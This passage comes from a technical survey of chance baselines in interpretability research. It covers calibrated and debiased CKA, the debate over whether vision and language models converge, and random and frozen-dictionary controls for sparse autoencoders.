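When the reported score is the highest over all layer pairs, the researcher must apply the same shuffle to every layer of the second model, recompute the score for every pair, and record only the highest. This is the max-statistic method with layer pairs in place of tokens. Gröger and colleagues found that calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum still left some inflation.

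The tests of the calibration method used synthetic data with 128 to 4,096 samples and 128 to 2,048 dimensions, drawn from normal and heavy-tailed distributions. For independent data, raw CKA rose with the ratio of dimensions to samples, while calibrated CKA stayed at zero and the false positive rate stayed at or below 5%. When the data contained a shared signal, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength. Another test compared two artificial models, each with 2 to 128 layers of pure noise. The maximum raw CKA rose with the number of layers, but the calibrated maximum did not.

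### Debiased CKA

A correction specific to CKA removes the self-comparisons that cause most of the inflation. It sets the diagonal of each table of dot products to zero and adjusts the remaining terms so that unrelated data score zero on average. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compared a 1,024 × 1,024 random matrix with others that had 10 to 250,000 columns. By the formula for chance CKA, the uncorrected score should rise from about 0.07 to 0.71 over that range. The debiased score correctly showed no similarity at any width. In Gröger and colleagues' own tests, their calibrated CKA closely matched this correction.

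*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) also corrects for sampling only some of the features. This correction matters more for brain recordings, which cover a small fraction of the neurons, than for a language model, whose coordinates are all available.

Debiasing can change which representation looks best. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding random noise to a representation, or shuffling the pairing, increased its uncorrected CKA with another representation. Noise spreads the variance over more dimensions, which raises the chance level. The paper therefore uses debiased CKA as its main score. It uses neighbour overlap only as a check, because overlap is noisy in small samples and depends on the choice of k.

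### The reanalysis of 204 model pairs

Gröger and colleagues then applied their calibration to the original 1,024 captioned images. They paired each of 12 language models from three families with each of 17 vision models from five families (204 pairs) and took the maximum similarity over layers, as Huh and colleagues had. For each measure they computed the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models, before and after calibration.

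| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The same pattern appeared when they compared language models with video models. They concluded that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods but not on a shared global geometry, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle's interest in relations between things.

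Gröger and colleagues say their hypothesis refines the Platonic one rather than refuting it. Two networks that agree on all distances also agree on neighbours, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, but networks can agree on neighbours without agreeing on all distances. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) cites their study as part of the evidence for convergence, which it calls "already overwhelming".

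The CKA trend also did not disappear as completely as the conclusion suggests. A correlation of 0.45 is weaker than 0.86, but it isn't zero, and the 204 pairs include only 12 different language models. All 204 pairs remained significantly similar by both kinds of measure, most with the smallest p-value that 500 shuffles allow. The vision and language models therefore share some global structure, but it is uncertain whether that structure grows with capability. Scoring above shuffled pairs is also easy, since two models that only separated portraits from maps would do so.

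The p-values assume exchangeability, meaning that every pairing of the inputs would be equally likely if the networks were unrelated. Grouped inputs, such as several frames from each video, violate this assumption. Gröger and colleagues therefore recommend restricted shuffles that preserve the groups, as in the EEG study.

### Layer maxima and the missing trend

Shi and colleagues argue that the CKA trend may have disappeared because of how the calibration treats the maximum. CKA's chance level grows with the layers' participation ratios, whereas the chance level of neighbour overlap is the same for every layer pair. The threshold for the maximum CKA therefore tends to come from the layer pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the best real match.

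Suppose a small model's best layer pair scores 0.30, and all its layer pairs have a chance level of 0.10. Ignoring random variation in the null scores, the calibrated score is 0.20/0.90, or 0.22. In a larger model, the best pair scores 0.35, also against a chance level of 0.10, but another pair has a chance level of 0.30. That pair sets the threshold, so the calibrated score falls to 0.05/0.70, or 0.07, even though the best match improved. Tokens that score highly with almost every direction cause the same problem in a vocabulary search.

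Shi and colleagues computed the rank correlation between language-model size and CKA within four families, again taking the maximum over layers.

| Family | Parameters | Raw trend | Calibrated trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ | 0.56–7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7–30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3–13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07–6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

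The trend persisted only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. In all four families, the threshold followed the highest chance level of any layer pair. When the team chose the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the language model, the calibrated trend kept its sign in every family. They conclude that global convergence "remains open".

That cautious verdict seems right, because their own results are mixed. Shi and colleagues predicted that calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum would restore the trend on LLaMA-1. It should have done so if the order of the two steps were the whole problem, but the trend came out at −0.88. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also have only three sizes each, so no trend within either family can have a p-value below 1/6.

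Preprocessing matters at least as much. Huh and colleagues' protocol clips extreme activation values, and with it the BLOOMZ trends at middle depth were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. When Shi and colleagues only scaled the vectors to equal length, both trends reversed, to −1.00 and −0.92. Rogue dimensions are a plausible cause, since clipping limits their influence. Shuffling the pairs cannot reveal the reversal, because the same preprocessing applies to every null score.

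The result for debiased CKA is also puzzling. Its chance scores average zero, and their standard deviation for 1,024 inputs is only about 0.0014, according to a formula in Shi and colleagues' paper. Subtracting a threshold that small should hardly change a correlation, yet Gröger and colleagues report a fall from 0.65 to −0.01. Shi and colleagues found that calibration moved the debiased trend by at most 0.06 in their four model families. They measured trends within families, not across all the models, but that alone does not explain the difference, so the two teams' calculations probably differ in some other way.

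### Neighbours among millions of images

Koepke and colleagues challenged the neighbour result by enlarging the collection searched for neighbours from 1,024 captioned images to 15 million. With k kept at 10, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. An overlap of 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level, so it would still pass a test against a shuffled baseline, even though the two models share less than 1% of their neighbours.

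In a small collection, two models may share a nearest neighbour only because the collection contains no closer match. Among millions of images, the vision model's nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues kept k, the number of neighbours compared, at 1% of the collection's size as it grew, the overlap stayed stable. They infer that comparing ten neighbours among a thousand inputs measures agreement on broad categories. On this view, the local similarity that remained after Gröger and colleagues' calibration and the global similarity that did not are "different views of the same coarse overlap".

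Shi and colleagues reply that a fixed k tests finer distinctions as the collection grows, so the score falls at least partly because the scale changes. They measured the fall on collections of 256 to 16,384 images. If the overlap is proportional to a power of the collection size, the exponent is −1 for unrelated models. The median exponent was −0.57 for pairs of a vision model and a language model, −0.21 for pairs of vision models, and −0.01 for copies of one language model trained from different seeds.

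The two accounts are compatible. A larger collection makes the test harder, but pairs of models of the same modality still pass it much more often than vision-language pairs. In Koepke and colleagues' data, same-modality pairs had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 even in the largest collections. Vision and language models therefore differ in their fine structure.

Some of that difference must come from the captions, which leave out most of what a picture shows. Koepke and colleagues tested this with machine-written descriptions of up to 500 words. Similarity increased with description length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. At that point, CKA between vision and language models was 83–92% of its value between vision models. A rank correlation of all the pairwise distances, which gives more weight to fine structure, was only 51–58% of its value between vision models.

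The trend with capability also depends on scale and on the choice of models. Among a million images, it disappeared at k = 10 and returned when k was 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 images. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models did not follow the line fitted to the older ones, and their similarity to DINOv2 levelled out. The trend partly held when capability was measured by text prediction or common-sense completion, which are closer to what language models train on.

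### Spanning trees and distances

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) defend a global form of convergence. They object that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once when comparing neighbour overlap with CKA, since neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore devised a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs. The score is the share of links that the two networks' trees have in common. After calibration, it was significant for all 204 model pairs and rose with capability, much as neighbour overlap did. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs.

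That near-perfect correlation is also a reason for doubt. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so much of the tree reflects local structure. In the six-word example, each network's tree has five links. Both trees contain the three links within the pairs (dog and wolf, car and truck, rose and tulip), but the two links that join the pairs differ. The score is 0.6, although the networks share no larger-scale structure. Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links for real vision and language models. The remaining shared links exceeded chance in at least 93% of model pairs, which is some evidence of common larger structure, but they showed no clear trend with model size.

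The evidence on whether the models agree on distances is less conclusive than either side suggests. Gröger and colleagues' evidence against agreement comes from a version of CKA that replaces the dot product with exp(−distance²/2σ²). With σ = 0.1, calibrated scores were about zero, but that setting may be too narrow to detect anything. Koepke and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.80 between an image and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is then 0.4, and the formula gives about two billionths. If even the closest pairs contribute almost nothing to the score, the score cannot show whether the models agree on their distances.

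The method used by You and colleagues is better suited to the question. They weighted each shared neighbour by how closely its distance matched in the two networks, after putting the distances on a common scale. Under their most tolerant setting, the score kept 85.6% of its unweighted value, which corresponds to a typical mismatch of roughly 16%. It kept only 5.8% under a setting that in effect required agreement to within about 1%, and the trend with capability flattened as the settings became stricter. A 16% mismatch might be close agreement, or it might be what any two sets of nearest-neighbour distances would show. Shuffling the distances among the shared neighbours would provide the missing baseline.

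Gröger and colleagues suggest that different training methods stretch the distances while preserving their order. Shi and colleagues checked this by predicting one network's squared distances from the other's. Allowing any order-preserving curve instead of a straight line explained only about 0.1% more of the discrepancy, so stretching is not the main reason the models differ.

### Shared data and untrained networks

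Gröger and colleagues leave open why neighbourhoods converge. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, offer an explanation based on the training data. They generated artificial languages that share abstract rules but differ in vocabulary and low-level grammar, and trained transformers to predict the next token. A sentence and its translation had similar neighbourhoods in the middle layers, even when separate models had learned the two languages. The similarity was greater when the languages shared more rules. An ideal predictor has to infer the shared abstract structure before it can choose a word, and the theory places that step in the middle layers.

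Doshi and colleagues preferred local measures because of the calibration results. Among these, they relied mainly on Information Imbalance, because neighbour overlap depends on sample size. Information Imbalance takes each input's nearest neighbour in one network and finds how that neighbour ranks by distance from the same input in the other network. The score is 0 for identical neighbourhoods and about 1 for unrelated ones.

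Similar neighbourhoods can also arise without training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. Shuffling the pairs does not control for this, because two untrained models given the same sentence both preserve some of its words. Calibrated CKA stayed at zero in one of Gröger and colleagues' synthetic tests, where two unrelated random networks processed the same random noise, but that noise probably had little structure to preserve.

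*Convergence Without Understanding* describes the similarity left after training as a residue of shared architecture and data statistics, but the scores for the trained and untrained models do not establish that. Training could replace similarity based on shared words with similarity based on meaning and still lower the total. The trained and untrained models may also have different participation ratios and therefore different chance levels, so comparing their scores requires a separate shuffled baseline for each.

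## Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often claim that a feature corresponds to a concept, or that two SAEs have found the same feature. They have tested such claims by randomizing either the network that supplies the activations or parts of the SAE itself. If an SAE scores as well on a random network as on a trained one, its features need not reflect anything the network learned. If a partly random SAE scores as well as a fully trained one, the score is poor evidence that the fully trained SAE found the right features.

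### Training and judging an SAE

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into feature strengths z, and a decoder, which rebuilds x from them:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function f sets most entries of z to zero and leaves none negative. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Standard training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

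Minimising the squared error makes the reconstruction more accurate, and the penalty, with weight λ, reduces the number of active features. TopK SAEs replace this penalty with a fixed limit, keeping only the k largest entries of z for each token. BatchTopK SAEs keep k entries per token on average across a batch, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature, below which its activation is set to zero.

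Nothing in this objective refers to concepts, so researchers judge the features with separate measures.

| Measure | Procedure |
| --- | --- |
| Explained variance | Divide the average squared error by the variance of the activations and subtract the result from 1 |
| Automated explanation score | One language model describes a feature from texts that activate it. Another uses only the description to predict which new texts activate it ("detection") or whether someone has marked the right tokens ("fuzzing") |
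| Sparse probing | Pick the one or few features that best separate examples of a concept from other texts, and train a probe on those alone |
| Causal editing | Copy feature values from "Tokyo" into "Paris", then check that the model places Paris in Japan but still says its people speak French |
| Cosine match | Find the highest cosine between a known or independently learned direction and any feature in the dictionary |

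### SAEs on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions.

| Version | What it keeps |
| --- | --- |
| Original initialization | The architecture and the weights saved before training |
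| All weights redrawn | The mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| All weights redrawn except embeddings | The same, plus the trained embeddings and unembeddings |
| Noise inputs | All trained weights, but every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector |

A language model explained 100 features from each SAE and was then scored on the fuzzing test. For Pythia-6.9b, scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped, while scores for the version with noise inputs stayed near chance. The gap between trained and randomized networks was wider in small models such as Pythia-70m. Explained variance was broadly similar for trained and randomized networks.

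The noise inputs show that the explanation procedure does not pass every feature. Unlike the noise control, a randomized network gives each token a consistent vector, which also lets a probe memorize words. An SAE can devote a feature to the vector for "dog", and the description "the word dog" is then accurate and passes the test.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens, and their results fit this explanation. For each feature, they took the texts that activated it most, computed the share pₜ of its total activation that fell on each token t, and calculated the entropy −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ. A feature that responds only to "dog" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained networks, the entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers hold more abstract features. In randomized networks,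 it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

Entropy distinguishes the networks only when combined with the explanation score. The noise inputs also gave consistently high entropy, because a feature that fires at random responds to many tokens. Features that respond to many different tokens and still have accurate explanations are better evidence that the network has learned something.

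Heap and colleagues offer a partial account of why a random network preserves the structure of its input. Suppose each input is a sparse combination x = Dz + ε, where the columns of D are feature directions, few entries of z are large and ε is noise. A random weight matrix W turns it into

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The directions have changed, but z has not, so an SAE may be able to find the same features as before. Random layers might also add sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors and Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network, SAEs could reconstruct both outputs with sparser codes than the original inputs. They leave open whether preserved or added structure matters more in transformers.

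Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found differences between trained and random networks. In one, explanation scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. In the other, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because rare words already mark rare concepts, whereas the record of a chess game has no rare symbol for a knight fork.

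In *PhysSAE*, Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026) applied a stricter version of the test to small networks trained to solve differential equations. For each equation, the null networks were either untrained or trained on other equations. They trained a separate SAE on each null network and recorded the highest correlation between any of its 512 features and each physical quantity. In the network for the heat equation, one feature correlated at 0.80 with the curvature of the solution, yet none of that equation's three quantities exceeded the 95th percentile of the null. Across six equations, 13 of 25 quantities exceeded it. Shuffling each quantity across the grid would have been useless as a null, because shuffling destroys smoothness and every smooth quantity would pass easily.

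### A synthetic test with known features

The true features of real activations are unknown, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made synthetic activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They trained four types of SAE with the correct sparsity and number of features, then measured the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest learned one.

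When all true features were equally common, three of the four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, matched 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times as common as others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

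Good reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE has found the true features. But the 7–9% figure is less bad than it sounds, because some features occur much more often than others. With the range of frequencies in the test, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. It therefore makes sense for an SAE with a limited budget to concentrate on the common features.

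The synthetic space is also crowded. Random directions in 100 dimensions have cosines with a standard deviation of 0.1, so when a feature of strength 1 is read with a simple dot product, the 19 other active features add noise of about 0.44. With 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the same calculation gives 0.26. The lower crowding would make more realistic data easier in this respect, although Korznikov and colleagues argue that such data would only be harder because real features are correlated. In an easier toy problem, Heap and colleagues found that SAEs recovered the true features almost perfectly when λ was in the right range.

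### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on real activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three baselines. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training. A soft-frozen decoder can change each direction as long as its cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at least 0.8. A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so chance largely determines which inputs activate a feature.

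The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features per token, averaged over three seeds.

| SAE | What it still learns | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | Everything | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | The encoder and limited turns of each direction | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | The whole encoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
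| Frozen encoder | All directions and the activation threshold | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

According to the abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The baseline figures come from the best baseline for each measure, which is the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for interpretability and editing. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. Across both language models and all the frozen variants, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The remaining comparisons are weak evidence of equality because there were only three seeds per SAE.

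None of the baselines is wholly random. The frozen-decoder baseline still trains an encoder of about 170 million weights, and the decoder directions used for the table are covariance-matched, so they already tend to lie along the axes on which activations vary most. Explanation scores and sparse probing depend only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, so random decoder directions affect these measures only indirectly. The frozen-encoder baseline is the more relevant null for them, and it does worse, with the lowest probing accuracy in the table and only about 30% of its features having explanation scores above 0.7.

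The soft-frozen decoder still lets its directions move substantially. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting position, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target that was initially perpendicular. By the best-of-N formula, the nearest of the 73,728 starting directions has a cosine of about 0.09 with any given target, and turning can raise that to 0.67. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting direction, and they attribute the baseline's success to "vanishingly small adjustments". Their calculation rules out exact alignment, but a direction can still reach a cosine of 0.67, which is about 32 standard deviations above chance in 2,304 dimensions.

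The results with tighter limits support the argument better. Raising the minimum cosine to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.4 with an arbitrary target, lowered probing accuracy from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. Both measures are evidently insensitive to the exact directions in the dictionary.

The editing score also needs a chance level. It averages success at changing the intended attribute with success at leaving others alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. A JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder collapsed on Llama-3-8B, with an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of 0.500, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. Editing hardly worked for any SAE at that layer, so similar scores there mean little. At Gemma's layer 12, where editing did work, the frozen decoder had about a quarter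 of the trained SAE's advantage over 0.5, while the soft-frozen decoder had all of it.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". This reading is right because two dictionaries can score the same on a measure and still differ in quality.

### An audit of the benchmarks

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured the noise in SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE and calculated how far apart scores from two single runs must be before the difference is reliable.

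| Test | Smallest reliable difference |
| --- | --- |
| Probing with one feature, 5 datasets | 0.035 |
| Probing with one feature, 113 datasets | 0.004 |
| Automated explanation score | 0.016 |
| Causal editing | 0.004 |

In probing, the frozen decoder and the trained SAE differ by 0.03, which is below the limit for the five-dataset test that Korznikov and colleagues used. Their averages over three seeds are less noisy than single scores, but retraining an SAE also adds variation. In editing, retraining adds much more variation than rerunning the test does, because the trained SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.049 across seeds.

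Chanin also checked the tests on synthetic data with known features. Sparse probing generally gave higher scores to SAEs whose directions were closer to the true ones. However, with 16 features per probe, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 at detecting single features, even though the average cosine similarity with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. With scores this close to the maximum, the test would not distinguish a mediocre dictionary from an excellent one.

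Two other SAEBench tests failed. Spurious correlation removal deletes the features linked to an irrelevant attribute and measures how much less biased a probe becomes. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the features linked to one class and checks that probes for other classes are unaffected. When the tests deleted 500 features, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. A perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on spurious correlation removal at its usual setting. Chanin advises against using either test and considers the 113-dataset version of probing the most reliable. Repeating the frozen-baseline comparison with that version would show whether the small probing gap is real.

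Stricter scoring can also separate trained dictionaries from random ones. In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) used SAE features to predict clinical trial outcomes and counted a feature as named only if a language model, given just the name, could identify the held-out passages that activate it. Of 11,082 candidate names, 1,772 reached the required correlation of 0.7. When Shen fitted the same predictor on a random dictionary, the share of its features that could get a valid name roughly halved. An average explanation score can hide such a difference, because many mediocre features can have nearly the same average as a mix of excellent and poor ones.

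Labels can still mislead when researchers count them. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), a study of small models with deliberately trained quirks, looks for SAE features whose labels match a model's quirk. It compares the share of relevant features with the 95th percentile of a noise baseline, and this comparison "leaves little valid signal".

### Matching features between dictionaries

If SAEs find the real features of a network, two SAEs trained from different random seeds should find the same ones. To check this, researchers pair each feature with its best match in the other SAE's dictionary and average the cosine similarities. This average is well above zero even for unrelated dictionaries, because each match is the best of many candidates (search inflation). The table applies the best-of-N formula to random isotropic directions.

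| Dictionary | Dimensions | Features | Typical best cosine by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 3,200 | 0.35 |
| Physics networks | 128 | 512 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-160m | 768 | 32,768 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 73,728 | 0.09 |

An average best cosine of 0.3 would be below chance in the synthetic test and far above it in Gemma. Patil and colleagues handle this well by computing the same score for two random dictionaries of the same size. The baseline must also use the same matching rules as the score. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) ignores the sign of the cosine, which in effect doubles the number of candidates. Other studies use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. This gives slightly lower chance scores because no feature can be matched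 more than once.

Instead of averaging the cosines, many papers count the features whose match has a cosine of at least 0.7. Chance practically never produces such a match among isotropic directions in 768 dimensions. It would do so only if the dictionary's directions were heavily concentrated in a few dimensions. For example, if 32,768 directions effectively occupied 25 dimensions, about two thirds would have a chance match above 0.7.

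Shared initialization is a more realistic danger. Korznikov and colleagues observed that after 10% of training, most decoder directions still had a cosine of around 0.8 or more with their starting points. If two SAEs start from the same seed and each direction keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its start, corresponding directions in the two SAEs will have a cosine of about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even if what they learned is unrelated. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report that every SAE in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, started from the same seed, and suspect that this explains another team's success in matching features between adjacent layers.

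Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with different seeds shared far fewer features than many had hoped. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, two 32,768-feature SAEs for Pythia-160m shared 42% of their features, and two 131,072-feature SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a Pythia SAE appeared in none of the others. Some of these had excellent explanation scores, so a good explanation does not imply that the feature would appear in another training run.

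SAEs with small dictionaries agree more with each other. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that an average of 93.3% of features matched across seeds in SAEs with only 15 features. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2. A feature reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time on average, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The study's figure is higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because it required only decoder directions to match.

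Removing the unstable features, those that almost never reappeared, damaged the reconstruction far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The team chose that ratio to compensate roughly for how rarely the unstable features are active. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different seeds occupy nearly the same subspace, so the SAEs may be describing one region with different axes. This overlap needs a baseline too, because the unstable features effectively span about 60% of GPT-2's dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would already contain about 60% of any direction's squared length. Stronger evidence for a shared subspace is that the main axes found with one seed describe the unstable features from another seed almost as well as the other seed's own axes do.

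Defenders of SAEs have also replied to criticisms other than the random-baseline studies. *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, for example, responds to a benchmark on which simpler methods steered models better than SAEs did. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, come closer to defending the claim that SAEs find real features. They assume that every activation is a sparse combination of fixed "atomic" features, and prove that under certain conditions an SAE too small to hold them all still recovers the most common ones. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones.

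Peng and colleagues compared the directions learned by different SAEs on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in each of five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, while principal components computed from the same collections shared at most 15%. Principal components are a weak baseline because axes with nearly equal variance can rotate freely from one sample to the next. A stricter baseline would be SAEs trained on Gaussian noise with the same covariance as each collection's activations, which would show how many matches come from covariance alone.

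Reproducible features may also have nothing to do with what the network learned. If a random network gives "dog" a consistent vector, SAEs trained on it from different seeds could all find a "dog" feature. Researchers who match dictionaries across seeds or datasets and want to credit the matched features to training should therefore also run the same matching procedure on SAEs for randomized networks.

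## What a passed null test leaves open

Passing a null test rules out one explanation for a score. If SAEs trained on the same network with different seeds share more features than SAEs trained on randomized networks, architecture and input text alone do not explain the match. The network may still not use the matched features, and a different set of features might have matched just as well.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with refusal. A probe may be able to predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request. The layer may still contribute nothing to the refusal, because an earlier layer could drive both. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer does affect refusal on the prompts tested, but it need not be the only mechanism, and the effect may not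 carry over to new attempts to get around the refusal. A similarity score that beats its null is correlational evidence, like the probe's, and is weaker than evidence from changing the activations. For instance, the rogue dimensions that dominate cosine similarity in GPT-2's last layers hardly affect its predictions.

### Similar but unused

Some models answer questions about images by first producing a few vectors, called latents, instead of written reasoning. Training pulls each latent towards the embedding of the relevant part of the image, and researchers often use the cosine between latent and target as a measure of quality. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) trained five variants of one such model. Across the variants, cosine correlated with accuracy on a visual search test at −0.94. Almost all of that correlation comes from two variants trained in stages, which had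 cosines of about 0.77 and an accuracy of 57%. The other three had cosines of 0.46 to 0.56 and accuracies of 70% to 72%. The result shows that close alignment does not guarantee accuracy, but five models are too few to show that alignment reduces it.

The corruption test is more informative. Zhang and colleagues zeroed the latents, added noise to them, or replaced them with latents from another example. None of these interventions changed any variant's accuracy by more than about four points, and the largest change was an improvement. The models had learned to answer largely without the latents. A chance baseline for the cosine would not have revealed this, because a latent can resemble its target as closely as the score indicates and still go unused.

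### Wrong maps between similar networks

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) distinguishes a descriptive test, which checks a property such as a similarity score, from a consequence test, which checks something that should follow if the claim is true. It defines three rates.

| Rate | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| Null acceptance rate (NAR) | Share of null candidates that the descriptive test accepts |
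| Positive acceptance rate (PAR) | Share of known genuine candidates that the descriptive test accepts |
| Consequence agreement rate (CAR) | Share of accepted candidates, excluding nulls, that also pass the consequence test |

One experiment fits a linear map W that predicts one Pythia model's activations from those of a smaller one. W passes the descriptive test if its R² on held-out text or the CKA between the two models' activations exceeds 0.5. But CKA does not depend on W. Rotating W at random therefore left the median CKA at 0.61, while the median R² fell from 0.82 to −0.96, which is worse than always predicting the average activation.

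The descriptive test accepted 12 of 20 null evaluations (five kinds of null map for each of four layer pairs), for an NAR of 0.60. The 12 acceptances are not independent, because four kinds of null leave CKA unchanged and so all pass whenever CKA exceeds 0.5, as it did for three layer pairs. The fifth kind, which uses a randomly initialized target network, lowers CKA to 0.03 and never passed.

Calibrating CKA against shuffled inputs would not catch a wrong claim about which direction in one network corresponds to which direction in the other, because the two networks really are similar. Held-out R², unlike CKA, depends on the map between them, but it isn't a complete safeguard either. A map fitted on mismatched text still had a median R² of 0.65, possibly because both models have very large activations at the first token regardless of the text.

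The consequence test changes the smaller model's activation at one position, passes the same change through W into the larger model, and correlates the resulting changes in the two models' predictions. The median correlation was 0.80 for the genuine maps and about 0 for every kind of null. The test accepted all four genuine maps and no nulls. It requires the two models to share a vocabulary, as the Pythia models do. The result was similar for protein models, where the descriptive test accepted 12 of 15 nulls and the two tests together accepted none.

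### Features that pass the null but not the intervention

In the study's SAE experiment, the descriptive test rejected every null, yet many of the features it accepted failed the consequence test. The team trained four SAEs on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and took each feature's "concept" to be the next token t with the highest

enrichment = P(next token is t, given that the feature is active) / P(next token is t)

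The descriptive test accepts an enrichment above 4. For each SAE, the nulls were a random direction, a feature with its coordinates scrambled, a noisy copy of a feature, and a feature that was almost never active. None of the 16 nulls had an enrichment above 1.2, so the NAR was 0. But these nulls were easy to reject. The features used to make the noisy copies had enrichments of 137 to 187, and the noise removed nearly all of that enrichment.

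The consequence test subtracts a feature's contribution from the activations and measures how much the prediction loss rises where the next token is t (ΔL_t) and elsewhere (ΔL_other):

S = (ΔL_t − ΔL_other) / (standard error of the difference)

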